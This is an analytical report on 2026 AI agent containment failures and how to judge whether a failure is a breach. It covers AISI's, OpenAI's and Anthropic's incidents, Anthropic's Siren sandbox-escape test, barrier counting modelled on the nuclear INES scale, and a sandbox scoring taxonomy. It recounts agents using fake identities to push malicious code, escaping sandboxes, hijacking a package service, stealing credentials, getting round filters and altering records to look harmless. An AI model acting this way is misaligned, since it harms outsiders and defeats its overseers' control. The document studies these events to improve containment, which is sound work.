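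In the worst sequence, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer, one of the people who approve changes to the project, to accept the code. The maintainer refused. Other agents later found and reused accounts and materials that an agent had left behind.

No technical control failed here. AISI ran the agents inside virtual machines to keep them away from its other systems, and no agent tried to break out. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes this case from Anthropic's own, because AISI had intentionally granted the access that Irregular's environment gave by accident. Willison was surprised that AISI had used no network sandbox. Given that and the missing classifiers, he was not at all surprised that agents attacked real targets.

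It is less clear whether the agents exceeded their authorised scope. The prompt named the simulated networks they could attack and listed several systems as off limits, according to OpenAI. It did not specify what internet use was allowed. AISI still counts the 19 actions as unsanctioned. GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another agent had left in public and put attack code on a publicly reachable server. AISI considered these actions unsanctioned because they involved real outside accounts and services and the task did not require them.

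That seems fair, because permission to download tools does not plausibly include permission to deceive a stranger, and no operator can list everything it has not allowed. Still, AISI had left part of the boundary unstated. In some runs, a prompt error also led the agent to think that the task had no solution within its scope. The error doesn't fully explain the behavior, because agents did the same in other runs where they had the instructions they needed.

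AISI is right to insist that this was not a sandbox escape, but that does not rule out a breach. The virtual machines successfully protected AISI's own network, but nothing comparable protected the public. AISI relied on the agents not to use their internet access against real people. It had considered this risk acceptable with earlier models and now admits that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. If the case for running the test depended on the agents leaving outsiders alone, then AISI's core safety boundary failed in 10 runs, even though no technical barrier did. AISI has similarly concluded that containment in its future tests should not depend on a model choosing to respect its limits.

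The outcome was still close to a near miss. AISI found no resulting harm in the real world, although some actions had limited effects there. AISI's own safeguards were only part of the reason. Its general security monitoring picked up unusual outgoing traffic on July 28, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. Two people unconnected with the test also helped. The maintainer rejected the code, and a member of the public grew suspicious of it and opened it in an isolated environment. According to AISI, harm was narrowly avoided in several cases, and this depended on human vigilance.

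How much the agents understood is uncertain. When someone publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. This suggests the agent knew it was doing something illicit, but an agent that thought it was playing an attacker in a game might do the same. AISI describes the evidence as mixed. It evidently does not attribute everything to its own set-up, since it titled its October follow-up *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*.

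### Attacks on a simulated outside

In September, AISI tested whether newer models would attempt this kind of attack when the outside world was simulated. The test ran in a sandbox without internet access, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*. AISI had again switched off the classifiers. A supply-chain attack compromises a piece of software to reach the people who install it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. All the targets were outside the scope of the test.

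This was not a breach, because the boundary that protected real people held throughout. But in terms of scope, GPT-6 Astra did much the same as the agents in July. The test is therefore evidence of how the model might behave without such a boundary, and the strength of that evidence depends on several details.

One of them is what the model had been told. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, GPT-6 Astra still completed attacks "occasionally", though at a lower rate. The 29.2% seems to come from the earlier, looser wording, so it should not be read as the rate at which the model broke an explicit limit.

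GPT-6 Astra also often asked for permission before it attacked, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. The model sometimes took this as approval, even when its reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated. One of the agents in the Hugging Face attack had similarly treated another agent's "GO" as authorisation. In both cases the model had some idea that it needed permission but accepted a very poor substitute. An approval step therefore gives an operator little protection unless a person, or at least a rule that can refuse, handles the requests.

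AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation, meaning the model may have noticed signs that its environment was artificial and behaved differently as a result. AISI concludes only that the model could possibly attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

OpenAI, by contrast, describes GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In OpenAI's simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. Both results can be true, because ordinary coding work gives a model less reason to exceed its scope than AISI's hacking exercise, in which AISI gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts. The share of completed attacks also depends on skill as well as willingness, since a weaker model may try and fail. Skill is probably not the full explanation, though,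 because AISI found that GPT-6 Astra also engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often.

### Does it matter what the system knew?

A model's beliefs are a poor test of whether a breach occurred, because they don't change what an outsider has lost. They are more useful for predicting what the model will do the next time a boundary is missing. If Claude attacked real companies only because it had been misinformed, telling it the truth should prevent most repetitions. If it would have attacked anyway, the operator needs a stronger boundary or a different model.

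Anthropic built a test called Siren to examine this willingness separately from skill, and published the results on November 24, 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026), Siren gives a model routine system-administration work in one of 26 sandboxes, each with a deliberate flaw that is easy to find. Something useful for the task, such as a credential, is outside the sandbox, and some tasks are impossible without it. The prompts may stress urgency or call for a thorough search, but they never give the model permission to leave. A second sandbox, cut off from the internet, surrounds the first, so a model that gets out harms nobody.

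Siren distinguishes between looking outside the sandbox, using what is there, and using it in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allows, and the results differ greatly depending on which is counted. Anthropic states, in an announcement reproduced by ETV Bharat, that its recent models looked or tried to reach outside in 21 to 32% of more than 1,700 scenarios. Infobae puts their rate of clear misuse at 0.6 to 1.6%, against 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5, the model behind most of AISI's incident. Some coverage has confused these measures. For example, *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026), a Russian news article, gives the misuse figures as the share of trials in which models tried to get out, which makes the recent models look far more obedient than they were.

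These rates don't measure how often models misbehave in real use, because Anthropic chose the flaws and temptations to provoke boundary crossings and ran the models without the safeguards in its products.

The most useful result for operators is that the models left the sandbox 68 to 96% less often when Anthropic described it to them and gave them six rules, including one to stop and report if they lacked access they needed. With these instructions, the recent models left it in about 2% of scenarios or fewer. This supports Anthropic's view that its July incidents would probably not have happened if the prompt had stated which systems were in scope. But Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports that Mythos 5 still left in nearly a quarter of scenarios even with the rules, so for that model a clear prompt would have been a weak replacement for a closed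 network.

Anthropic also tried combining the rules with a tool for reporting flaws and a filter that checked each command before it ran. According to The Free Press Journal's *Jensen Huang Bets On AI Agents*, five of the six models then showed no clear misuse, and Mythos 5 showed it in 0.1% of scenarios. Two of the models completed about 9% fewer tasks as a result, which is a small loss if the alternative is an agent getting into someone else's database.

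It is less clear why the newer models behave better. Clubic reports that they mentioned they might be being tested in 43 to 67% of scenarios, compared with 29 and 36% for the two older models. They might therefore have held back because they suspected a test, in which case they could behave worse in real work. Another possible reason is that Anthropic had trained them not to cross such boundaries, though the company says this does not fully explain the improvement in Mythos 5.2.

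Oscar O'Rahilly, one of Siren's two lead researchers, has suggested that the effect may run in the opposite direction. *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* reports him saying that, in other experiments at Anthropic, Claude sometimes kept to its limits better when it believed the situation was real. The July incidents partly fit this idea. Mythos 5's reason for continuing was its belief that it was in a simulation, and the research model stopped when it discovered that its target was real. Opus 4.7 does not fit, because it carried on regardless.

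All of this relies heavily on what models write while they reason, and that record is incomplete. AISI tested various models for cheating, which it defines as pursuing a goal through unintended or unauthorised means, and every model attempted it. The models often didn't mention the cheating in their reasoning, and they did not reliably admit it when asked. It is therefore only weak evidence of innocence if a model never considers in its transcript whether its target is real. Network logs can show whether a control was in place and what the agent reached, and the written task shows at least part of what the operator had authorised. No comparable record exists of what the agent knew, so a definition of "breach" that required knowledge would leave many cases undecided.

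## Which tests separate a contained failure from a breach?

People look at four things when they decide whether a failure was a breach: what the agent knew (the knowledge test), whether anything passed a boundary without permission (the crossing test), whether the failure affected anyone outside (the harm test), and how much protection was left (the barrier test). Few people say which test they are relying on, so two readers can agree on every fact of an incident and still disagree about whether it was a breach.

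### The crossing test

Under the crossing test, a breach occurs whenever an AI system crosses a boundary without permission. This is close to ordinary security practice, in which an intruder has broken into a network even if he leaves without taking anything. The test's main advantage is speed. Staff can find a forbidden connection in a log within minutes, but may need weeks to find out what it led to. They also don't have to guess at the system's motives or decide how much harm is enough to count as a breach.

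The boundary has to be in the right place, though. SC Media's commentary *AI agents need boundaries they can't override* argues that it must include every system that trusts or acts on what the agent produces. The commentary comes from a research team that presented seven cases of sandbox escape in programming tools, in which restricted agents got past their limits through trusted software outside the sandbox. OpenAI's package service played a similar role in July.

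One complaint about the crossing test is that it treats very different events alike. Under the test, it is a breach when one agent opens a single file in the wrong folder and also when hundreds of agents take over another company's servers. With tens of thousands of agents at work, small crossings will be common, and staff who get the same alarm for each one will learn to ignore it.

The test can also miss a crossing made up of permitted steps. Forrester's *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?* describes an agent that is allowed to look up individual customer records for support work. It retrieves 200 of them in separate queries and compiles them into a database that no employee has permission to export. Each query is within the rules, so a control that checks one request at a time would find no crossing.

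An operator can address the complaint about proportion by recording every crossing as a breach first and grading it afterwards. The crossings at OpenAI in early May were trivial, but an operator that had logged each one as a breach would have had a pattern to examine well before July. Forrester's example is harder to answer because an operator can set limits on totals as well as on single requests, but only for the combinations that somebody has thought of.

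### The harm test

Under the harm test, a failure is a breach only if it harms someone outside the containment or at least changes something there, because containment exists to protect the people and systems outside it. This reserves the word "breach" for events the public has reason to care about. If a company announced a breach every time an inner barrier failed, people would soon ignore the announcements.

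Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, describe the harms from this year's incidents as relatively small and the agents as bad at hiding their traces. They reject the assumption that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic and would rather identify specific risks, such as cyberattacks, and defend against those. But they still want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they want urgent investment in controls. So even people who stress how little damage there has been may not want the amount of damage to decide whether a failure counts as a breach.

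The harm test makes the verdict depend on luck. In the UK AI Security Institute's July incident, an open-source maintainer turned down malicious code that an agent was pressing him to accept. If he had been less careful, the Institute's failure would have been the same, but the verdict would have been different. Harm is also slow to measure and easy to undercount. According to *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, Hugging Face had to rebuild roughly a third of its infrastructure. A list of what the agents copied would not include that work.

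Someone who favours the harm test can reply that operators should fully investigate near misses too, without calling them breaches. This is reasonable if operators do investigate near misses as thoroughly as breaches, but OpenAI's handling of the June 27 alarm is a reason to doubt that they do.

### The barrier test and the nuclear precedent

The barrier test grades a failure by how many independent barriers remained between it and harm to anyone outside. A failure that left three barriers in place was mild, while one that left none was a breach, even if no harm followed. This avoids the harm test's dependence on luck, and it distinguishes small failures from large ones, which the crossing test cannot do.

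Nuclear engineers have graded events in this way since 1990 on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) manages. The IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) explains how to place an event on the scale, which runs from 0, for an event with no safety significance, to 7, for a major accident such as Chernobyl. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and Levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below.

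Officials rate an event for its effects on people and the environment, for damage to the radiological barriers inside a major facility, and for any weakening of defence in depth. The highest rating counts. The designers included defence in depth because the vast majority of events are failures of equipment or procedures, and many of these have no consequences. A scale based only on consequences would rate all of those at 0, whether they were trivial faults or near-disasters.

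They also set a ceiling. An event that only made an accident more likely can't go above Level 3, a "serious incident", however little protection remained. It can reach Level 3 only where the worst possible accident would be at Level 5 or higher. For reactors that are shut down and for most other large facilities, the basic rating comes from this table:

| Independent safety layers left | Worst possible accident at Levels 5–7 | Worst possible accident at Levels 3–4 | Worst possible accident at Levels 1–2 |
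|---|---|---|---|
| More than 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 or none | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Operating reactors have their own tables, which follow the same principle. In one of the manual's worked examples, ice partly blocked a power station's water intake, and one reactor ran for about an hour without on-site backup power. The public grid was still supplying power, and nothing happened. The manual still rates the event at Level 3, because a grid failure would have left the reactor without the power to cool its fuel. The grid connection did fail later that morning, but part of the backup was working again by then.

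The IAEA says a layer of protection should fail no more than about once in every hundred times it is needed. It counts two warning instruments that feed the same automatic lock as one layer with the lock, and it counts two pumps as separate layers only if they don't rely on the same support system. Surveillance counts as a layer only if someone can act on what it finds. By that rule, the tool that raised the alarm at OpenAI on June 27 was not a layer, because nobody stopped the run.

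Officials can raise the basic rating by one level, within the ceiling, if the event reveals a common cause of failure, poor procedures or a weak safety culture. One sign of a weak safety culture is a repeat of an event that the operator did not take enough care to learn from. The manual also allows officials to treat absent or misleading information as a common cause. Both Claude and the people running Anthropic's tests were wrongly told that there was no internet access, and that false statement would be a good candidate for a common cause.

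### How much protection does a second barrier add?

The barrier test is only as reliable as its assumption that the barriers fail independently. If two barriers each fail once in 100 attempts and their failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 attempts (0.01 × 0.01).

Now suppose a tenth of each control's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a shared password. Reliability engineers call this fraction the beta factor. The shared cause disables both controls in 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of attempts. Each control's remaining failures occur in 0.009 of attempts and are still independent, so they coincide in 0.009² of attempts. The total is 0.001 + 0.009² = 0.001081, or about once in 925 attempts. This is almost eleven times the rate of 0.0001 that would apply if all the failures were independent.

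Adding a third control exposed to the same cause of failure barely helps. The chance that all three fail is 0.001 + 0.009³, or about once in 999 attempts. Cutting the share of failures due to that cause from a tenth to a hundredth helps far more, because even two controls would then fail together only about once in 5,050 attempts. An operator with money for one improvement should usually spend it on separating the existing controls.

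In the same example, if one control has failed, the chance that the other has failed too is still 1% when the controls are independent, but about 11% with the shared cause. An operator that finds one failed control therefore has reason to check the others before relying on them.

Nobody knows the right beta factor, the share of failures that have a common cause, for the controls around AI agents. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares one safety technique that fails once in a hundred times with ten techniques that each fail once in ten. If the ten were fully independent, they would all fail only once in ten billion times. The paper examines whether real techniques come close to that independence.

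Experience with software suggests that separate safeguards may not fail independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers worked separately from one specification. Their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if the failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. Programs written by AI models show the same pattern. In a study of twelve models and 224 problems, a majority vote among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models that resemble it. A monitor built from the same kind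 of model as the agent it watches may therefore add less protection than it seems to.

These findings about programming errors may not carry over to containment. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), a paper on automated checks on what agents do, identifies the closest earlier measurement as an experiment with seven layers of defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. In that experiment, the pair of layers that stood out depended on how the researchers labelled the results, so they could not say which mechanism was responsible. They also tested only single messages to one model and did not measure the correlations between defences for agents. The beta factor of a tenth is therefore only an illustration. The true figure must have been much higher in OpenAI's test environment, because several boundaries depended on one package service.

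### Where the comparison with reactors fails

Unlike a reactor, an AI agent can search its containment for weak points. The IAEA excludes security events and malicious acts from its nuclear event scale, which is a reason for caution about applying the scale's numbers to a system that behaves like an attacker.

The example figure of one failure in a hundred describes a part that fails occasionally. A software flaw behaves differently, because the barrier holds every time until an agent finds the flaw, then fails every time for any agent that knows about it. The number of attempts also matters, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Even if a pair of controls failed together only once in 10,000 attempts on average, there would be about a 63% chance of at least one double failure in 10,000 attempts.

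INES allows officials to lower a rating if a layer was out of action for only a couple of hours, because another fault is unlikely to occur in that time, but an agent already looking for a way out may well use those hours. A reactor also holds a known amount of radioactive material, which limits the worst that can happen, whereas the worst an agent can do depends on what it manages to reach. An operator may therefore not know which column of the table applies.

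In OpenAI's own timeline, the agents got past their barriers one at a time over several days and kept what they had gained at each stage, including passwords and instructions for one another. OpenAI recommends several independent controls for each purpose, expecting that agents would then have to bypass them all at once, which the timeline suggests is too hopeful. Controls that fail one after another can protect well only if somebody notices the early failures and fixes them.

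In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra of METR calls it a "losing battle" to concentrate only on securing test environments, because agents with the same motivations will be much more capable in six months. Kapoor and Narayanan are more optimistic. They think known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack and that control can keep pace if companies invest enough in it. Both views could be right, since Cotra is talking mainly about future agents and the claim about known methods is about July's agents. But if agents do improve as quickly as Cotra expects, a count of barriers will go out of date with every new model.

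The barrier test can still be used in a stricter form. An operator should count a barrier only if people or agents at least as capable as the system have tried hard to break it, and only if the system can't reach the barrier from wherever it has got to. The second condition can rule out even security monitoring. The New Indian Express article reports that the agents that took over one of OpenAI's research clusters on July 19 also obtained credentials for the security tool that was supposed to be monitoring them.

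### The knowledge test

What the system knew is worth considering because it helps predict what the system will do next. Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* contrasts an Anthropic model that mistook real systems for part of its exercise with an OpenAI model that seems to have recognised the boundary and treated it as an obstacle. A model that treats boundaries as obstacles will probably try to get past the next one too.

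Without this test, operators would miss one recent case. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true* reports that OpenAI disclosed on November 18 that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them. Nothing passed a boundary, nobody was harmed and every barrier was still in place, but few operators would want to keep using that agent without finding out why it wrote the scripts. OpenAI suspects a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, but it isn't sure.

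Vincent, in *The key to agentic security*, objects that security can't depend on telling deception from error when the outcome may be the same. He is chief technology officer of a company that sells a security platform, so he has a commercial interest in securing things other than the model, but his point is sound. In *The ‘War Games’ Problem*, published by Homeland Security News Wire, a scholar of technology law denies that agents "go rogue" at all, arguing that nobody should be surprised when software tries every option if nobody specified the limits. That describes the UK institute's July test fairly well, because the prompt did not say what internet use was allowed. It is less convincing for OpenAI's agents, whose instructions limited them to one named weakness.

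Deciding whose knowledge should count is also difficult. War on the Rocks' *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* describes agents that set hidden tripwires to learn about the scorer, even though they understood that this could end their own runs. Other agents refused to join what one of them called "clearly infrastructure hacking". Most of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, so there may be no single answer to what "the system" knew.

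An agent's conduct can partly substitute for evidence of what it knew. If a control refuses an agent and the agent looks for another way round, as happened on July 9, an accident is unlikely, whatever the agent wrote in its reasoning. The same is true if it uses a stranger's password or alters a record. It still matters whom the agent meant to mislead. OpenAI found that agents had tried to falsify their records, but it saw little evidence that they were trying to mislead human reviewers rather than the automated scorer. According to the news site The Decoder, METR wants investigators to establish whether an agent actively deceived people, whether several instances colluded, and whether it would have behaved worse in other circumstances. METR accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months. An inquiry that long can inform a decision about whether to keep using a model, but it is too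 slow for deciding whether to stop a run.

### Can the operator undo the failure, and did it notice?

The four tests leave out two things that should affect the verdict. One is whether the operator can put everything back as it was. OpenAI seemed to have done this when it rebuilt its package service in early July, but the research model had been in training while the message board and the route to the internet were open. OpenAI later concluded that this training had reinforced the use of improvised channels between agents, and had probably made it easier for the agents to think of using the package service as a message board again.

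A containment failure during training is harder to undo than the same failure during a test, because the model may learn from it. If it does, repairing a server won't fix the problem, and the operator has to retire the model or go back to a copy saved before the failure. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and the models derived from it.

Leftover files matter too. Deleting the old administrator accounts would not have kept agents out on July 19, because the agents could make new credentials from the key material they found.

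Before an operator can undo anything, it has to be able to stop the system. The UN's scientific panel on AI defines loss of control, in the words of Hindustan Times, as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells its agents to stop and then checks that they have lost their access and are no longer doing anything. The organisation has to run the drill on agents working together, since a test of one agent can miss what a group can do. An operator that has never run such a drill has little basis for calling a failure reversible.

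The other missing criterion is detection. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, published by the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, Verma (2026) argues that laboratories quickly tightened containment after the summer's escapes, but that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. On this view, stronger containment is only half a solution, because nobody can contain a failure they haven't detected.

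Evidence from outside the laboratories supports this. According to Tewari's *Agentic AI*, India's computer emergency team found in October that agents undergoing tests had read business records and personal data at several Indian organisations. The organisations learned of it only because the AI companies reviewed their own records and told them. Tewari also relays a security consultant's account of a swarm of agents that stole a company's data and encrypted its files in 14 minutes. The company did not notice for about four and a half hours. Both accounts are second-hand, but they agree with Anthropic's experience in its own tests.

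OpenAI's case doesn't fit as well, because the failure on June 27 was in how people responded to an alarm. An operator that improves only detection may get more warnings without responding to them any better.

Whether the operator detected the failure should still count in deciding whether it was a breach. If nobody notices that a barrier has failed, nobody repairs it, and the remaining barriers have to hold for much longer. An operator that found its own failure within an hour also has better grounds for believing it knows everything that happened than one that heard about the failure from the victim. If the operator can't tell from the logs what an agent did with its access, the cautious assumption is that the agent used it.

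### The verdicts on OpenAI's timeline

The table shows the results of the four tests on each of four dates. In the table, a failure counts as a breach under the barrier test if none of OpenAI's own independent barriers remained between the agents and outsiders.

| Date (2026) | Crossing test | Harm test | Barrier test | Knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 26: agents reach the internet, and some write to Hugging Face with strangers' tokens | Breach | Breach only if a small outside effect is enough | Breach | Undecided |
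| June 26: agents become administrators of the package service | Breach | No breach | Breach | Undecided, but the conduct was deliberate |
| July 8: agents get back onto the internet | Breach | No breach | Breach | Probable breach |
| July 11: agents run code on Hugging Face's servers | Breach | Breach | Breach | Breach |

All four tests give the same result for July 11, so nobody disputes that date. By then, agents had written that Hugging Face was out of scope but had carried on anyway. The disagreement is about the 46 days before July 11.

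The harm test gives the strangest results. If a small outside effect counts as harm, the May 26 event was a breach, because agents used real people's tokens and left a repository on another company's platform. The June 26 and July 8 events were not, since OpenAI has reported no outside damage from either. Anyone who relied on this test would have thought the situation was improving in June, while the agents were gaining control of the service that several boundaries depended on.

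The crossing and barrier tests agree on all four dates but disagree elsewhere. On May 12, an agent left a note for others and so crossed the separation OpenAI had intended, but the block on internet access was intact. This is a breach under the crossing test and a contained failure under the barrier test. "Contained failure" seems the more sensible description.

The barrier verdicts depend heavily on whose barriers count. Hugging Face's own defences held until July 11. If they count as a layer, the three earlier events were failures with one layer left. On INES, they would rate near the top of the range for incidents but below any accident, provided the worst possible outcome was bad enough. A good argument against counting Hugging Face's defences is that OpenAI could neither control nor test them, and Hugging Face had never agreed to help contain OpenAI's experiment. On that view, OpenAI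 had no barriers of its own left in the three earlier events.

The barrier test also gives a clear answer only after someone has specified what the barriers were supposed to prevent. On May 26, the agents did not yet control the package service, so one barrier still protected OpenAI's internal systems. The failure was contained with respect to OpenAI's infrastructure but was a breach with respect to the public.

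The knowledge test is weakest for the early dates, which Wijk and colleagues hardly examined. Agents can hardly make themselves administrators by accident, but acting deliberately does not show what they believed the rules were. From July 8, the transcripts show agents working openly on ways to cheat, so a breach is the more likely verdict. Even then, some agents that went online may not have known that the internet was forbidden.

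These verdicts have the benefit of hindsight. OpenAI recognised the June 26 takeover on July 5 and did not learn of the July 8 escape until after its alarm on July 19, so no test could have helped on July 8. A test could have helped on July 5 and 6, before testing restarted. The barrier test would have prompted OpenAI to ask what would stop the agents if the repaired service had another flaw. Nothing would have, because the service was still connected to the internet.

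### A procedure for reaching a verdict

The following procedure is a synthesis of the four tests and the two further criteria. It is not an established standard.

1. **Identify the core safety boundary.** Use documents written before the failure, so that nobody can choose the boundary to suit the outcome. If there are none, take the last independent barrier that the operator itself controlled between the system and outsiders.
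2. **Look for a crossing.** Include results that the system reached by combining permitted steps. If there was no crossing, record any attempt, review the system's behaviour as in step 6, and go no further.
3. **Check whether the core safety boundary held.** If a crossing got past it, or met no resistance because it was missing, call the event a breach even if there was no harm. If the boundary was missing but nothing crossed, stop the run and treat it as uncontained.
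4. **If the boundary held, count the other barriers that remained.** Treat barriers that share a service, a credential or an untested assumption as one. Leave out strangers' defences and any alarm that nobody acted on. If only the core safety boundary is left, stop the run until someone has attacked that boundary and failed to get through.
5. **Ask what the operator can't undo and how long the failure went unnoticed.** Include anything a model may have learned from the failure. If the records can't show where the system went, assume that it used all the access it had.
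6. **Use harm and conduct to choose the response.** Harm outside determines who needs help and how urgently. Signs that the system deliberately got round a control bear on whether to keep running that model. The absence of either is no reason to withdraw a finding of breach.

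## How are levels of containment defined and measured?

To count the barriers left after a failure, an operator has to know how strong each one was beforehand. The word "sandbox" doesn't show how strong a barrier is, because one team uses it for an ordinary container and another for a virtual machine with no network connection. People have tried to measure the difference by scoring how a sandbox is built and by having AI models try to break out of one.

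### The agent sandbox taxonomy

*The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, which a software developer published in March 2026, divides a sandbox into seven layers and scores each one separately. This open project is a proposal, not an official standard, and its first version is still awaiting review by other engineers. It covers 26 products so far.

Each layer gets a score from 0 to 4 for strength, meaning how hard it is for the agent to get round the control. The network layer shows how the scale works:

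| Strength | Meaning | Example for the network layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No enforcement | The agent can connect to anything |
| 1 | Cooperative: the agent can ignore or bypass the control | Programs are supposed to use a filter, but the agent can connect without it |
| 2 | Software-enforced: the agent can't get round the control from inside, but the operator can change it | All traffic has to pass through a separate filtering program |
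| 3 | Kernel-enforced: the core of the operating system applies the control, and nobody can weaken it during the session | The kernel blocks connections to unapproved addresses |
| 4 | Structural: the protected thing, or the route to it, doesn't exist inside the sandbox | The sandbox has no network device |

Each layer also gets a score from 0 to 3 for granularity, or how finely the operator can adjust the control. An on/off switch scores 1, a list of permitted or blocked items scores 2, and rules that inspect the content of each request score 3. More granularity does not mean more safety, since a sandbox with no network device scores 4 for strength but only 1 for granularity. Fine control is useful when an agent needs some access, such as permission to read database records but not delete them.

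The project's scoring guide, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, gives a control no more than 1 if it has an override the agent could use, however sophisticated the rest of it is. A control that depends on the wall around the agent can't score higher than the wall, since an agent that gets through the wall also gets past the control. A log kept outside the sandbox can score higher than the wall, because escaping doesn't give the agent power over the log.

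Human approval earns no score because the protection comes from the person rather than the sandbox. GPT-6 Astra's habit of treating an automatic reply as permission is a good reason for this rule, though it may seem harsh.

### One sandbox, scored

E2B is a cloud service that runs agents' code in small virtual machines. The taxonomy gives it these scores:

| Layer | What it controls | Strength (0–4) | Granularity (0–3) |
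|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compute isolation | What separates the agent from the host computer | 4 | 1 |
| 2. Resource limits | How much processing power, memory and disk space it can use | 4 | 2 |
| 3. Filesystem boundary | What it can read, write and delete | 4 | 1 |
| 4. Network boundary | What it can connect to | 2 | 2 |
| 5. Credential management | Whether it can see passwords and keys | 1 | 1 |
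| 6. Action governance | Which operations it can perform with the access it has | Not covered | Not covered |
| 7. Observability and audit | Whether anyone can see what it did | 1 | 1 |

With the missing layer counted as 0, the strength scores add up to 16, an average of about 2.3. That average looks respectable even though an agent in this sandbox can read any password the user passes to it, and nothing in the product stops the agent from using that password to delete a company's data on another server.

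The average is misleading because extra strength in one layer can't make up for weakness in another. The taxonomy therefore lists seven threats and the layers each one depends on. Data theft, for example, counts as "addressed" only if the filesystem, network and credential layers all score at least 2. E2B scores 4, 2 and 1 on those layers, so it only partly addresses data theft. Under the guide's rules, E2B fully addresses three of the seven threats: spread to other systems, escape from the sandbox, and exhaustion of the host's resources.

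A hypothetical sandbox that scores 2 in every layer has a lower average than E2B, but it fully addresses six of the seven threats. It falls short only on escape, which requires a compute score of at least 3. Raising E2B's credential score from 1 to 2 would add only 0.14 to its average, but it would be enough to address data theft. Averaging is also questionable because the scores are ranks, so a control that scores 4 is not twice as strong as one that scores 2.

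No product scored so far covers all seven layers, so the taxonomy recommends combining products and taking the higher score in each layer. Adding a policy tool called Warden to E2B raises each of the last three layers to 2, so together they address all seven threats, according to the scores. This assumes that the two products don't weaken each other. But adding a component can weaken containment. OpenAI added its package service partly to reduce the agents' direct contact with the internet, and the service became their main way out.

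### What the scores leave out

A score describes what a product can do when the operator sets it up properly. If a product has a network filter that is off by default, the score counts the filter and a separate note mentions the default. An actual installation may therefore be much weaker than its score suggests. For example, Irregular's test machines were supposed to have no internet connection, which would have scored 4 for the network layer, but they were online, which scores 0.

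The project supplies a small program that operators can run inside a sandbox to check which controls are working. Among other things, it tries to connect to well-known public addresses, so it would probably have exposed the mistake in Irregular's environment. A clean result is evidence that the settings are right, but the program does not try to break out, so the result is only weak evidence that a capable agent could not find a flaw in them.

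Most published scores have not had even this check. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion article by the chief executive of the software vendor Coder, notes that nearly all of them come from reading documentation. He tried to score OpenAI's July test environment from public disclosures, but found too little information to score compute isolation, resource limits or the filesystem. He gave the network boundary a 2, and credentials and action governance a 0 or 1 each.

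His reason for the credential score is doubtful. He cites the stolen credentials that the agents used at Hugging Face, but this layer covers what an agent can see inside its sandbox, and the agents found those credentials on the internet and on Hugging Face's own servers. The score itself still seems right, because OpenAI had given its agents a shared credential for the package service. OpenAI's technical report also fills one of his gaps by describing the agents' environment as containers. Under the scoring guide, a container normally gets a 2 for compute isolation unless there is evidence of something stronger.

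Under the taxonomy's rules, scores of 2 for both compute isolation and the network are enough to count the threat of spread to other systems as addressed. With these scores, OpenAI's environment would have passed on that threat, even though it materialised in July.

Raising the pass mark to 3 would not fix this, because the network score measures how hard it is to bypass the filter. On July 9, OpenAI's filter blocked a direct connection, but the agents got out through a destination that the filter was meant to allow. To catch that, a scorer would also have to score the systems that can be reached through each permitted destination.

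The Coder executive identifies two other omissions. The taxonomy has no layer for what happens after containment fails, such as shutting the agents down or replacing stolen passwords. Its audit layer scores how complete and tamper-resistant the logs are, but not how quickly an alarm reaches a person. Both omissions are reasonable in a scale for grading sandboxes before anything goes wrong, but they mean that a high score doesn't indicate how long a failure would last. In July, the length of the failure mattered at least as much as the strength of the containment.

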